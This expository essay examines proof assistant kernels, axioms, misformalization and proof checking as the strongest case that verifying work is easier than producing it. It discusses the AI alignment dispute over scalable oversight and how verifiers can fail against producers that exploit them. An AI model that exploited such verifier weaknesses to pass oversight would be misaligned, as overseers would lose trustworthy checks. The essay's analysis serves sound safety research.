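# Machine-checked mathematical proofs as the limiting case of easy verification

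## What a proof assistant checks, and three senses in which judging can be easier than doing

A proof assistant is a computer program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for the program to check every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them when a proof is too long for referees to trust, and engineers use them to prove that software does what it should. Each has a kernel, a small component that is the only part that can accept a proof. The kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules, which takes no mathematical insight, and it works the same way whether a proof has one line or millions.

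Machine-checked proofs are the strongest example of a broader claim, that judging a piece of work is easier than doing it. A mathematician may take years to find a proof, which a program with no mathematical talent can then check. If the claim fails for these proofs, it probably fails everywhere. Any difficulty that remains even here is likely to be worse in law, medicine or engineering, where there is usually no kernel to check the work.

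### A theorem in one line

The software company LambdaClass, in *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, starts from about the simplest theorem one can write in Lean:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the formal statement, here that 1 + 1 = 2. The part after `:=` is the proof. The word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", means that both sides compute to the same value. The kernel computes both sides, gets 2 each time, and accepts the proof.

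A slightly richer example, adapted from the same guide, has an assumption in it:

```
theorem sum_pos (a b : Nat) (ha : a > 0) : a + b > 0 := by omega
```

In English, the statement is that for any natural numbers a and b, if a is greater than zero, then so is a + b. The proof is the single word `omega`, the name of a tactic (a program that searches for proofs) that handles simple arithmetic. The tactic writes a full proof in Lean's internal language, and the kernel checks that proof without relying on the tactic, so a bug in `omega` should lead to a rejected proof, not a false theorem.

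LambdaClass' own version of this theorem also assumes that b is greater than zero. The conclusion doesn't need that assumption, but the kernel accepts the theorem with or without it, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement. A person has to read the statement to decide whether it is as strong as it could be, whether it is useful, and whether it is what its author had in mind. Even for this one line, the reader has to know that `Nat` in Lean includes zero. (If it began at one, the theorem would be true but hardly worth stating.) The definitions of the terms are therefore part of the formal statement too, and a theorem from current research may depend on a great many of them. LambdaClass gives the example of a proof that a sorting function returns a list of the right length, which doesn't establish that the list is sorted. A formal statement that differs in meaning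 from the informal one it should express is called a misformalization, and the kernel cannot detect it.

A Lean proof can also depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The three standard ones are `propext` (statements that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (any nonempty collection yields an element) and `Quot.sound` (related objects become equal once a construction glues them together). Users can add their own axioms, including false ones. The Lean manual gives an example that declares a falsehood as an axiom and proves in the next line that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

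Lean can at least make such an axiom visible. It tracks which axioms each proof depends on, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. The list is empty for 1 + 1 = 2. If a proof has a gap, which authors mark with `sorry` while they work, the list includes `sorryAx`. Someone who trusts the checker therefore only has to read the list of axioms, which is short and nearly always the same, and the formal statement, which differs for each theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

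The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be a reason to believe the result. It includes the kernel, the axioms, the formal statement, and the compiler and hardware that the kernel depends on.

### Cost, capability and reliability

The phrase "judging is easier than doing" can mean at least three things. In the resource sense, judging a piece of work takes less time, money or computation than producing it. In the capability sense, a judge can assess work that the judge could not have produced. In the reliability sense, the judge's verdicts are almost always right, even when the producer wants the judge to accept a false result.

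People often shift between these senses, partly because the usual examples don't require them to tell the senses apart. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as a prime example, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve and moments to check. This shows that judging can take less time than doing. But it is weak evidence that people can judge work they couldn't do themselves, because most people who can check a sudoku could also have solved it.

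Peer review takes far less time than writing a paper, but it isn't very reliable. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviewers spending three hours each). When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so the result is less impressive than Leike takes it to be, even for so little effort. The reviewers' judgments carry some information, but an author would still have a fair chance of getting a weak paper accepted, especially with a second try at another conference.

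Checking the translation of a contract is easier than producing it, but only for another translator. Someone fluent in both languages can check it reliably, and faster than translating from scratch. The client, who most needs the check, can't do it at all if they read only one of the languages.

Leike's example of nutritional supplements shows that checking a product can take less skill than making it and still be costly. A laboratory technician can test whether a capsule contains what the label claims without knowing how to manufacture supplements. But the equipment is expensive, so most buyers never find out, and mislabeled supplements stay on the market.

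Research on language models has the same ambiguity. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that the term "generation-verification gap" covers several distinct phenomena, including the psychological difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list, and the computational difference between finding a solution and checking it. Evidence for one of these differences is not necessarily evidence for the other.

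It can also be hard to tell which reading a measurement supports. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems step by step, with human annotators as the standard. Each model's share of correctly graded steps was consistently higher than its share of correctly written steps. The paper concludes that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks, which is the capability reading. But a grader that marked every step correct would match the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were correct, so the result means that the models graded better than such a grader would have. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that a weaker judge can handle a stronger producer, since every judge here had the same ability as the producer.

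The reliability sense is the most demanding, because a judge who does well on ordinary work may do badly on work selected for the judge's approval. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrates this with a small task, recovering a hidden program of four instructions drawn from a set of six. A judge looked at N candidate programs and picked the best. One judge ran each candidate on eight test inputs and counted the matches. The other was a simple statistical model that scored candidates on surface features, such as which instructions appeared next to each other. With one candidate, the program matched about 8% of the test points on average. With 2,048 candidates, the judge that ran the programs found ones that matched 83%. The statistical model's picks improved until N was around 512 and then got worse, down to 10%, while the scores it gave kept rising.

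Picking the top scorer from a large pool was enough to fill the top of the list with the judge's mistakes, even though nobody in this experiment tried to deceive anyone. The statistical judge was deliberately crude, and when Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the test with a much larger space of programs, the quality of its picks levelled off instead of collapsing. Still, the experiment shows why a judge's accuracy on typical work is a poor guide to its accuracy on the top scorers from a large pool.

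### The dispute in AI alignment

The question matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI systems come to do work that people can't, someone will still have to decide whether the work is good, and many plans for supervising AI assume that judging the work will be easier than doing it. Leike, who was at OpenAI when he wrote his essay, listed "evaluation is easier than generation" among his five reasons for optimism. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have AI systems do alignment research and people evaluate it. His talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same idea as a common theme of scalable oversight, the family of methods that train AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

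Leike acknowledged exceptions. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and it's easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a file is one. He also granted that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that such cases aren't marginal. In a short post, he denied that verification is easier than generation in general. Many people got that intuition from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, which suggests that checking is easier than solving. But because NP includes only problems that are easy to check, Wentworth argued, this supports only the much weaker claim that verification is easier than generation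 among problems where verification is easy.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly verify, for every program, whether it halts.

One comment under the post replied that the example compares an easy case of writing with the hardest cases of checking. If you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you don't have to work out whether it will ever find one. You can reject it and ask for a plainer program. Judging is much easier when you can refuse anything unclear than when you must rule on everything.

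Another comment traced the difficulty to the words "for every program". A producer can stick to cases they understand, but a judge has to handle any input, and an adversary will look for one that the judge gets wrong. On this account, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and writing secure software may be easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure. Defenders of easy verification answered that a security flaw is usually easy to recognise once somebody points it out, so a person with an AI assistant hunting for flaws could do well. Critics replied that a flaw nobody could recognise would also be missing from anyone's list of examples, and that confirming and repairing many flaws doesn't prove that none are left.

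The most important reply for proof assistants is that the producer in the halting example handed over a program without giving any reason to believe that it halts. Whether a program does what it should is undecidable in general, but checking whether a given text is a formal proof that it does is routine. If a program halts, a proof that it halts always exists, because a complete record of the run up to the final step is enough. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, and no computable function of the program's length bounds how long it can be, but the judge can then refuse the program. Requiring a proof puts the burden on the producer, so the adversary's freedom to submit anything is no longer a threat, as long as the checker has no faults.

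Wentworth returned to the question in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which discusses his disagreement with Paul Christiano. In Wentworth's account, Christiano's hopes for alignment rest on delegating much of the work to AI. Wentworth wrote that most of the goods in his house turn out, on close study, to be bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the discussion that followed, he imagined an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He said he couldn't verify the proof because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions describe them correctly.

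A commenter objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, because verification only has to be easier than generation, not easy in itself. On this view, a hidden flaw in a fridge is a counterexample only if building a better fridge from scratch would take less work than spotting the flaw. This seems right on the cost and capability readings. Wentworth replied, using the reliability reading, that if even one property of an AI system is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify, the difficulty of verifying it blocks the whole plan. So a good part of the disagreement is about how much harm a single missed error would do, and a shopper and someone overseeing a powerful AI system can reasonably give different answers.

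Machine-checked proof figures in several positions in this dispute, the most hopeful being that it shows easy judging is attainable. Reddy M and Karmakar ask for a verifier that is sound, efficient and robust against a producer trained to exploit it. They hold that such verifiers, including proof kernels, exist today only in formally grounded domains. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post, one commenter suggested that people who delegate alignment work to an AI should require a proof with the work.

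A second view is that proof only moves the hard judgment into the statement being proved. The fridge is one example, and Wentworth gave another from programming. He said that specifying in a formal language what he wants from a contractor's code would take him at least as much work as writing the code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a paper on the mistakes language models make when writing specifications, makes the same point: "verification is cheap only after the specification exists".

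Others regard formal proof as a special case with little bearing on the work that most needs a judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research is full of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and which humans systematically misjudge. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful but makes a similar distinction. He is especially optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and would use much of it to help automate the conceptual research that neither can settle.

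## The case that a small kernel makes judging easy in all three senses

People who cite proof assistants as evidence that judging can be easy start from how little a kernel has to do. In Lean and Rocq, a proof is an expression, called a term, and every term has a type. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as a number or a list. In these proof assistants, each statement is also a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

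### One proof, rule by rule

Here is a Lean proof that "A and B" implies "B and A":

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The proof is a function that takes a proof `h` of "A and B" and returns a proof of "B and A". Another part of Lean first fills in details that the author left out, such as the type of `h`. The kernel then goes through the completed term:

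1. The term `h` has type A ∧ B, because the function declares it that way.
2. `And.right` turns a proof of "p and q" into a proof of q, for any p and q. So `h.right` has type B.
3. `And.left` turns a proof of "p and q" into a proof of p. So `h.left` has type A.
4. `And.intro` turns a proof of p and a proof of q into a proof of "p and q". Here it receives a proof of B and then a proof of A, so the result has type B ∧ A.
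5. The whole function turns a proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B ∧ A, so its type is A ∧ B → B ∧ A.
6. That type matches the statement, and the kernel accepts the proof.

If the proof had been written as `And.intro h.left h.right`, the function would have had type A ∧ B → A ∧ B. It would have been a valid proof of a different statement, so the final comparison would have failed. The kernel's checks don't depend on what A and B mean.

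*The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk) gives a complete set of rules for ordinary logic, in a version that Gerhard Gentzen devised in 1934. The rules fit on a page, and the proof above uses five of them. Kernels based on types arrange the rules differently but don't need many more. The checker described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) has five typing rules in all, and logical principles such as `And.intro` are added as constants with declared types. The checker relies mostly on the rule for applying a function to an argument. If M turns proofs of A into proofs of B, and N is a proof of A, then M applied to N is a proof of B. Lean and Rocq have further rules, for example for definitions by recursion, but their kernels apply them in the same mechanical way.

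Shulman (2016), in *What is a Formal Proof?*, uses a soundness theorem to explain why a series of such small steps is a reason to believe the conclusion: if the assumptions are true, then so is whatever the rules derive from them. He has only seen such theorems proved one rule at a time. For instance, if "A and B" is true, then B is true, so the rule behind `h.right` never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If every rule has this property, then so does any proof built from the rules, however long. The checker can therefore test each step without using any information about where the argument is going.

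The best support for the capability reading is that a kernel needs no more ability to check a hard proof than an easy one, because both consist of the same kinds of steps. For human readers, Barendregt and Wiedijk rank some famous theorems by who can verify the usual proof. A student can follow the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, while the classification of the finite simple groups takes a group of specialists. They also report that people who formalize mathematics sometimes finish a proof before they fully understand it. However, a person who relies on the kernel gets only a verdict and still has to understand the statement.

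### Keeping the whole proof, or only the theorem

A sceptic may accept the rules and still distrust the program that applies them. N. G. de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in the Netherlands in the late 1960s and created the first computer proof checker, answered that the proof assistant should store the complete low-level proof, so that anyone who doubts the verdict can check it again with a small program of their own. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) notes that this program's author can be someone who "absolutely distrusts the supplied proof". Henk Barendregt named this the de Bruijn criterion in 1997, and *On Kernel Size* quotes him as saying that one should be able to verify the checking program "by hand". Rocq and Lean both follow this design.

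At Stanford in 1972, Robin Milner's proof assistant, LCF, ran on a shared computer that could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs quickly filled its memory. For the next version, at Edinburgh, he had the system carry out each proof step, keep the resulting theorem and discard the step. Mike Gordon, who worked on the system, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room.

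Something then has to stop users from writing down theorems they haven't proved. Milner made "theorem" a protected type in the programming language ML. A user can hold theorems, pass them around and print them, but only the kernel's functions can create new ones, and each of those functions carries out a rule of logic. This is the LCF architecture. Isabelle uses it, and so does HOL Light, in which the proof from above looks like this:

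```
let th = ASSUME `A /\ B` in
DISCH `A /\ B` (CONJ (CONJUNCT2 th) (CONJUNCT1 th));;
```

`ASSUME` creates the theorem that "A and B" follows from itself. `CONJUNCT2` and `CONJUNCT1` extract B and A, `CONJ` joins them in the new order, and `DISCH` turns the assumption into the left side of an implication. When the program finishes, the user has a theorem but no record of the steps that produced it.

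Only one of these five functions, `ASSUME`, belongs to the kernel. The others are programs that call the kernel. Harrison's *HOL Light* lists the ten primitive rules, most of which concern equality. One, `TRANS`, takes a theorem that s = t and a theorem that t = u and returns the theorem that s = u. Another substitutes terms for variables. Even "and" is defined through equality, with "p and q" abbreviating the equation (λf. f p q) = (λf. f ⊤ ⊤), which holds when p and q both equal ⊤ ("true"). HOL Light also has three axioms (on functions, choice and infinity) and two principles for introducing definitions.

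The LCF design saves memory by not storing proofs, but this leaves a sceptic with no proof to check. They have to trust the kernel that ran and the ML type checker that stops other code from creating theorems without the kernel. They could check a stored proof with a kernel they wrote themselves. Paulson, one of Isabelle's developers, thinks advocates of stored proofs are a little too pleased with this advantage. He would rather add a third safeguard, proofs that people can read, because an independent checker "is still a great heap of computer code".

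How big a heap depends on the system. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, an older research proposal, gave these figures for kernels at the time:

| Proof assistant | Kernel size (lines of code) |
|---|---|
| HOL Light | 700 |
| Isabelle | 5,000 |
| HOL4 | 6,000 |
| ProofPower | 7,000 |
| Rocq (then Coq) | 14,000 |

Other sources put HOL Light's kernel at about 400 lines, but the difference is mostly in which lines they count. A set of notes on *HOL Light* reports 396 lines of code in the 2016 version, plus 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments, for a total of nearly 700. The phrase "the small kernel" can obscure the fact that proof assistants have different kernels. Rocq's is larger, mainly because its logic is richer.

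Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful checker for a real task, deciding whether a program from an untrusted source is safe to run. A user had to trust 2,668 lines in total. The checking program was 803 lines of C, of which 428 read the input and 167 checked types and compared terms. It compiled to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough that a determined person could read them all and rule out tampering by the compiler. Users of software that ran Java programs at the time had to trust between 50,000 and 200,000 lines.

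A small kernel helps with reliability because people can inspect it closely. Wiedijk cites a rate of about two bugs per thousand lines for production software and perhaps 0.1 for space missions. At the production rate, we would expect one or two bugs in HOL Light's kernel and 28 in Rocq's, which has 14,000 lines. These numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, since kernels get more scrutiny than most software and most bugs wouldn't let a false theorem through. But they suggest that careful reading isn't enough for a kernel the size of Rocq's.

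It is also feasible to prove a small kernel correct. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed but incomplete model of its own core. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so Harrison needed an additional assumption. Wiedijk explains that such a proof shows that the program implements its logic correctly, but doesn't help a reader who doubts the logic itself. The proof still leaves less to take on faith, because the assumption takes only a few lines to state, while the program takes hundreds.

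### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Hardly anyone writes proofs in primitive rules. Harrison's `REAL_ARITH` procedure for HOL Light, which runs to several dozen pages of code, proves facts about real numbers. For example, it can prove that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. Users don't have to trust it, just as they don't have to trust Lean's `omega`, because it can create theorems only by calling the kernel's functions. A faulty step raises an error. At worst, Harrison notes, a bug might return a true theorem other than the one the user wanted, and a simple comparison catches that.

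A proof's correctness doesn't depend on its origin, so the kernel treats proofs by mathematicians, search programs and language models the same way. The judge doesn't need to know how the language model works or whether its makers trained it to be honest. Appel and colleagues expected theorem provers to be "large and ugly", because no prover of fixed size handles every theorem and people keep adding features to handle more. A large, ugly prover is tolerable if the checker stays small.

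The same property keeps the judge reliable however many attempts it receives. The statistical judge in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment did worse with a very large pool because the candidates it wrongly scored highly ended up ranked at the top. A kernel that correctly implements a sound logic makes no such mistakes. If an AI system submits a million failed proofs and the next one passes, that one is still a proof. This is the strongest part of the case on the reliability reading, and few other kinds of judge have a similar protection.

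Appel and colleagues insist that the adversary may provide only the proof. The axioms, the statement and every definition used in the statement must reach the checker by a trusted route, or the adversary could supply a false axiom or an empty theorem. In their system, these axioms and definitions took 1,865 lines, more than twice as many as the checking program. Definitions used only inside the proof are harmless, because the checker examines them with the rest of the proof.

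### Finding a proof and checking one

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn described the same imbalance between producer and judge that came up in the discussion of Wentworth's post. He called a theorem prover an automated professor, who does harder work but may choose the topic, and a checker an automated student, who "is supposed to digest whatever is served to him". The student can do this because a fixed procedure can always determine whether a text is a proof of a given statement, even though no such procedure can determine for every statement whether a proof exists.

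Alan Turing proved in 1936 that "there can be no general process" for determining whether a formula is provable. The blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces the passage in which he announced this. A machine can try every possible text in order of length and check whether each one is a proof. It will eventually find a proof if one exists and run forever otherwise, but nobody watching it run will know whether a proof exists.

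If one asks only for proofs of at most k symbols, the search must end, because there are finitely many texts of that length, but their number grows exponentially with k. In 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann to ask how much a machine could improve on trying them all. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, calls the letter arguably the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The logician Sam Buss later proved that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, which has no "for all" or "there exists". A fast general method for finding short proofs would therefore give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

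Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Buss did prove a claim of Gödel's that the search takes time at least proportional to k, but a checker needs about that much time just to read the proof. So nobody has ruled out that finding a proof of bounded length takes nearly as little time as checking it. The claim that checking takes less effort than finding rests here on the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP and on long experience of how hard it is to find proofs. The capability and reliability readings don't depend on the conjecture, since the kernel's rules would be just as simple and sound if P equaled NP.

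The claim about checking is better supported. A fully explicit derivation gives the rule and the earlier lines that justify each line. The checker visits each line once, so checking time is roughly proportional to the length of the text. De Bruijn thought verification would never be feasible without this linearity. His project tested it in the early 1970s on a complete textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated into Automath without simplifying anything. De Bruijn reported that the relation was linear from beginning to end, and that speed was never a problem, though memory was.

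Thirty years later, Appel and colleagues measured their checker on a proof that took 287,285 lines when written out in full. Type checking took 9.4 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. A fully explicit proof can be exponentially longer than the version its author wrote, because the same expressions recur inside one another. The checker avoids this by storing each repeated expression once and pointing to it. An early version spent most of its time substituting terms for variables, and skipping expressions that had no variables to replace made type checking more than ten times faster. Keeping checking time roughly proportional to proof length therefore took engineering work.

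Part of the gap between how hard a proof is to produce and how hard it is to check comes from formalization, which makes the producer's job harder. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week, compared with half a day to write the page informally. Wentworth complains that NP contains only problems that are easy to check. The same complaint applies to formal proofs, because logicians designed them to be easy to check. Optimists reply that a great many questions that don't look easy to check can be put in this form, as long as someone other than the checker does the work.

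Program safety is a good example. In the system of Appel and colleagues, a program is a list of integers, each of which encodes a machine instruction. It is safe if it never reaches an illegal instruction or touches memory outside its permitted range, wherever it sits in memory and whatever the registers and the rest of memory contain. Testing can't establish this, because ten 32-bit registers alone have 2^320 possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the program may run forever from any of them. A proof of safety covers every case, yet it is a finite object that a checker can go through once.

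Induction, the standard way to prove something about all natural numbers, shows on a small scale how this is possible. With HOL Light's library, a user proves that m + n = n + m for all m and n by proving it for m = 0 and then proving that if it holds for m, it also holds for m + 1. These two short arguments settle infinitely many cases. A proof that a program halts is useful to a judge for the same reason, and the judge can turn away producers who don't provide one.

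### Very long proofs and very slow computations

Turning producers away has its own drawback, because some true statements have only enormously long proofs, and even a short statement may need a proof longer than any library could hold. There is no computable limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof, given the statement's length. If there were, one could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every text up to that limit, and Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every statement.

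One can even construct an example by formalizing the sentence "this sentence has no proof of fewer than 10^100 symbols". If it had such a proof, the system could also disprove it by checking that proof, so the system would be inconsistent. In a consistent system, then, the sentence has no proof that short and is therefore true. The system can prove it by going through every shorter text and confirming that none is a proof of it, but nobody will ever write that proof down.

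Proponents of formal proof can accept all this. They compare the effort of checking a proof with the effort of producing it, and a judge never has to read more than the producer managed to write. But this comparison covers only proofs that someone has actually produced, and it gives no assurance that every true claim has a proof of manageable size. Stronger axioms sometimes make proofs shorter, but the judge then has to trust the stronger theory. Gödel showed in a 1936 paper, which Buss (2021) discusses in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, that moving to a higher-order theory of arithmetic makes some proofs drastically shorter.

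Slow computation is a more practical problem, because it can make a very short proof take a long time to check. Checking time is proportional to the computation, and the word `rfl`, which was the whole proof that 1 + 1 = 2, can set off a computation of any size. The Ackermann function, for example, takes a few lines to define but grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. One could offer `rfl` as a proof that this number is odd. The claim is true, but a kernel that followed the definition step by step would need far longer than the age of the universe to confirm it.

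Barendregt and Wiedijk call the policy behind this the Poincaré Principle, under which certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can check them. They admit that the principle makes it harder to keep the checker simple, but defend it because the basic steps of computation are simple. Without it, proofs that rely on long calculations would be huge. HOL Light instead runs every step of a calculation through its primitive rules. The calculation is then part of the proof, so checking time is again proportional to the number of steps, which may be very large.

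A judge can also set a time limit. In the discussion under the blog post by Bauer described below, Matt Oliveri suggested giving users a "cancel" button and letting the producer worry about slow proofs, as a website's owner has to worry about slow pages. A kernel that runs out of time hasn't accepted anything false, so slow computation mostly affects how much time and computing power judging takes. It also affects reliability somewhat, because developers add code to speed up computation in the kernel, and that code has to be trusted too.

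### Bauer's objection

The argument so far assumes that the checker receives a complete derivation. In *What is a formal proof?* (2016), a reply to Shulman, Andrej Bauer pointed out that in practice it almost never does. Shulman had written that a proof assistant should contain a reasonably faithful internal representation of the whole proof. Bauer, who helped develop an LCF-style proof assistant called Andromeda, thought this requirement was too strong.

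His evidence came from Rocq, the system people usually cite for storing its proofs. He wrote that its compiled files leave out large parts of the derivation, namely the reasoning that shows two expressions to be equal. The files are closer to instructions for rebuilding the proof, which can take the checker a lot of work. Users share source files instead of compiled ones and recompile them. These source files rely on search procedures that may never finish. The complete derivation exists only as a trace of what the checker did while it ran. Bauer also teased colleagues who insist that checking must always terminate, since many of them have struggled to get Rocq or Agda (a related proof assistant) to finish computations that would terminate in theory but took far too long.

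Bauer still trusted the theorems, because he thought it was enough that anyone could run the proof assistant again and get the same result. But he denied that people gain much by storing derivations and rechecking them. If he is right, linear-time checking applies to derivations that mathematicians rarely handle, and the de Bruijn criterion loses much of its appeal.

Günter Rote replied in the comments that a source file is more like a proof sketch, and that the formal proof is the full sequence of elementary steps. He wanted every system to eventually be able to print that sequence so that an independent program could check it in linear time. He also doubted that full proofs are too big to share. The Flyspeck project, which formalized a proof of the Kepler conjecture, had produced a low-level version that compressed to about 100 megabytes and reportedly ran much faster than the original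 source. Oliveri thought the comparison unfair, because the original source had to search for steps that the low-level version listed. He proposed saving the results of the search in a compact script, much as people send compressed video because reconstructing the raw frames is faster than transferring them.

Bauer answered that a stored derivation adds little in an LCF system, because performing a logical step is exactly as complicated as checking that someone else performed it correctly. Confidence comes from a second, independently written kernel. Rote would presumably welcome one too, so he and Bauer are closer on reliability than the exchange suggests. Shulman was largely persuaded. He added a note to his post saying that he had been wrong to focus on whether checking always terminates, and that he wanted access to derivations mainly to compute with them.

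The best form for a proof depends a lot on how far the judge trusts the producer. Bauer was writing about mathematicians who cooperate, and he said that proof-carrying code, where a stranger sends a program together with a proof that it is safe, has different requirements. There he would restrict the form of the proofs, for example by demanding a low and explicit limit on checking time, and accept that the producer would have to work harder. Another reason to restrict the form is that a source file in an LCF system is a program, so the judge has to run the producer's code to recheck it. An explicit derivation is only data, so a judge who has reason to distrust the producer should prefer it even if it takes up a few hundred megabytes more.

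## What it took to check the four color theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem

Three famous proofs give an idea of how much work checking takes in practice. Human referees struggled with each of them, and each now has a formal version. AI agents wrote nearly all of the most recent formal version, in August 2026. For each proof, this section describes what the referees could settle on their own, how much work it took to produce the formal version and to check it, and what a person still had to read.

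### The four color theorem

The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions have the same color. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) traces the problem to the 1850s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer for part of the work.

Their proof starts from the assumption that some maps need a fifth color. The smallest such map can't contain certain small arrangements of regions, known as reducible configurations. The simplest is a region with three neighbors. If you merge it into one of its neighbors, you get a smaller map, so four colors are enough. When you put the region back, its neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one for the region.

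Appel and Haken needed a list of reducible configurations such that every candidate for the smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. To show that their list was complete, they gave each region with d neighbors a charge of 6 − d. If exactly three regions meet at every corner, the charges add up to 12 by Euler's formula, so some regions have a positive charge. They then moved charge between regions by fixed rules, which doesn't change the total, and showed that every region whose charge is still positive has a configuration from the list nearby. They checked this part by hand and used a computer to check that the configurations, of which there were about two thousand, were reducible.

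A referee could in principle follow the part of the proof done by hand, though it was extremely tedious. For the rest, the referee had to trust the computer or write another program. Haken had a different reason for confidence. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a blog post that recalls a conversation with him, reports that he could almost always see at once whether a configuration was reducible, while the computer took a long time to decide. He said that if one turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find a replacement. This gave Haken good reason to believe the theorem, but it didn't help a referee who couldn't judge configurations as he could.

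In 1997, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof, with 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. Checking the rules by hand is about as tedious as it was in 1976, according to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), which gives a similar proof. But Robertson and his coauthors also supplied scripts that let a computer check this part in a few minutes. A reader still had to trust the program that processed the scripts and the one that tested the configurations.

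Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, began working on this problem in 2000, using Rocq. He first proved that part of the 1997 code was correct, but only relative to a specification, which could itself be wrong. He decided that the only way to check the specification was to formalize the entire theorem. If the specification were wrong, the argument from the program's output to the four color theorem would fail at some point, and the kernel would reject it. He finished in 2005, working with Benjamin Werner.

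In outline, his method makes the case-checking program a part of the proof:

1. Write the program in Rocq's own language, as a function that takes a configuration and returns `true` or `false`.
2. Prove in Rocq that whenever the function returns `true`, the configuration is reducible.
3. For each configuration, have the kernel run the function and confirm that the result is `true`. This is the same kind of step as the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 by `rfl`, but the computation is far longer.
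4. Combine the general proof with the results to conclude that every configuration on the list is reducible.

The proof doesn't have to list the individual cases, because the kernel checks them when it runs the function. Nobody has to read the program either, since a bug that made it return `true` for an irreducible configuration would have made the second step impossible.

*Four Color Theorem Verified in Coq* (2005) quotes Gonthier's claim that formal verification removed the proof's "two weakest links", which were people checking the combinatorial arguments and people checking that the custom programs did what the proof needed. The result still depends on a processor, an operating system, Rocq (the new name for Coq) and a compiler, but these are general-purpose products that people test every day on unrelated work. People need to review only about 0.2% of the formal text, which consists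 of the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

Gonthier completed his proof of the four color theorem five years after his first attempt, although he didn't work on it the whole time. He writes that formal proofs are "very difficult to produce", and that he took on the theorem mainly to find out what a modern proof assistant could do.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of space. In August 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long text with three large sets of computer calculations.

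Twelve referees worked on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture for years until, as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, they became exhausted and quit. The full proof came out in 2006, nearly eight years after he submitted it. The referees had checked many individual claims and found them all essentially correct. According to an account of the review quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), this gave them "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness" of the approach. But they couldn't certify the proof. The journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, announced that it might not check the computer part of a proof line by line.

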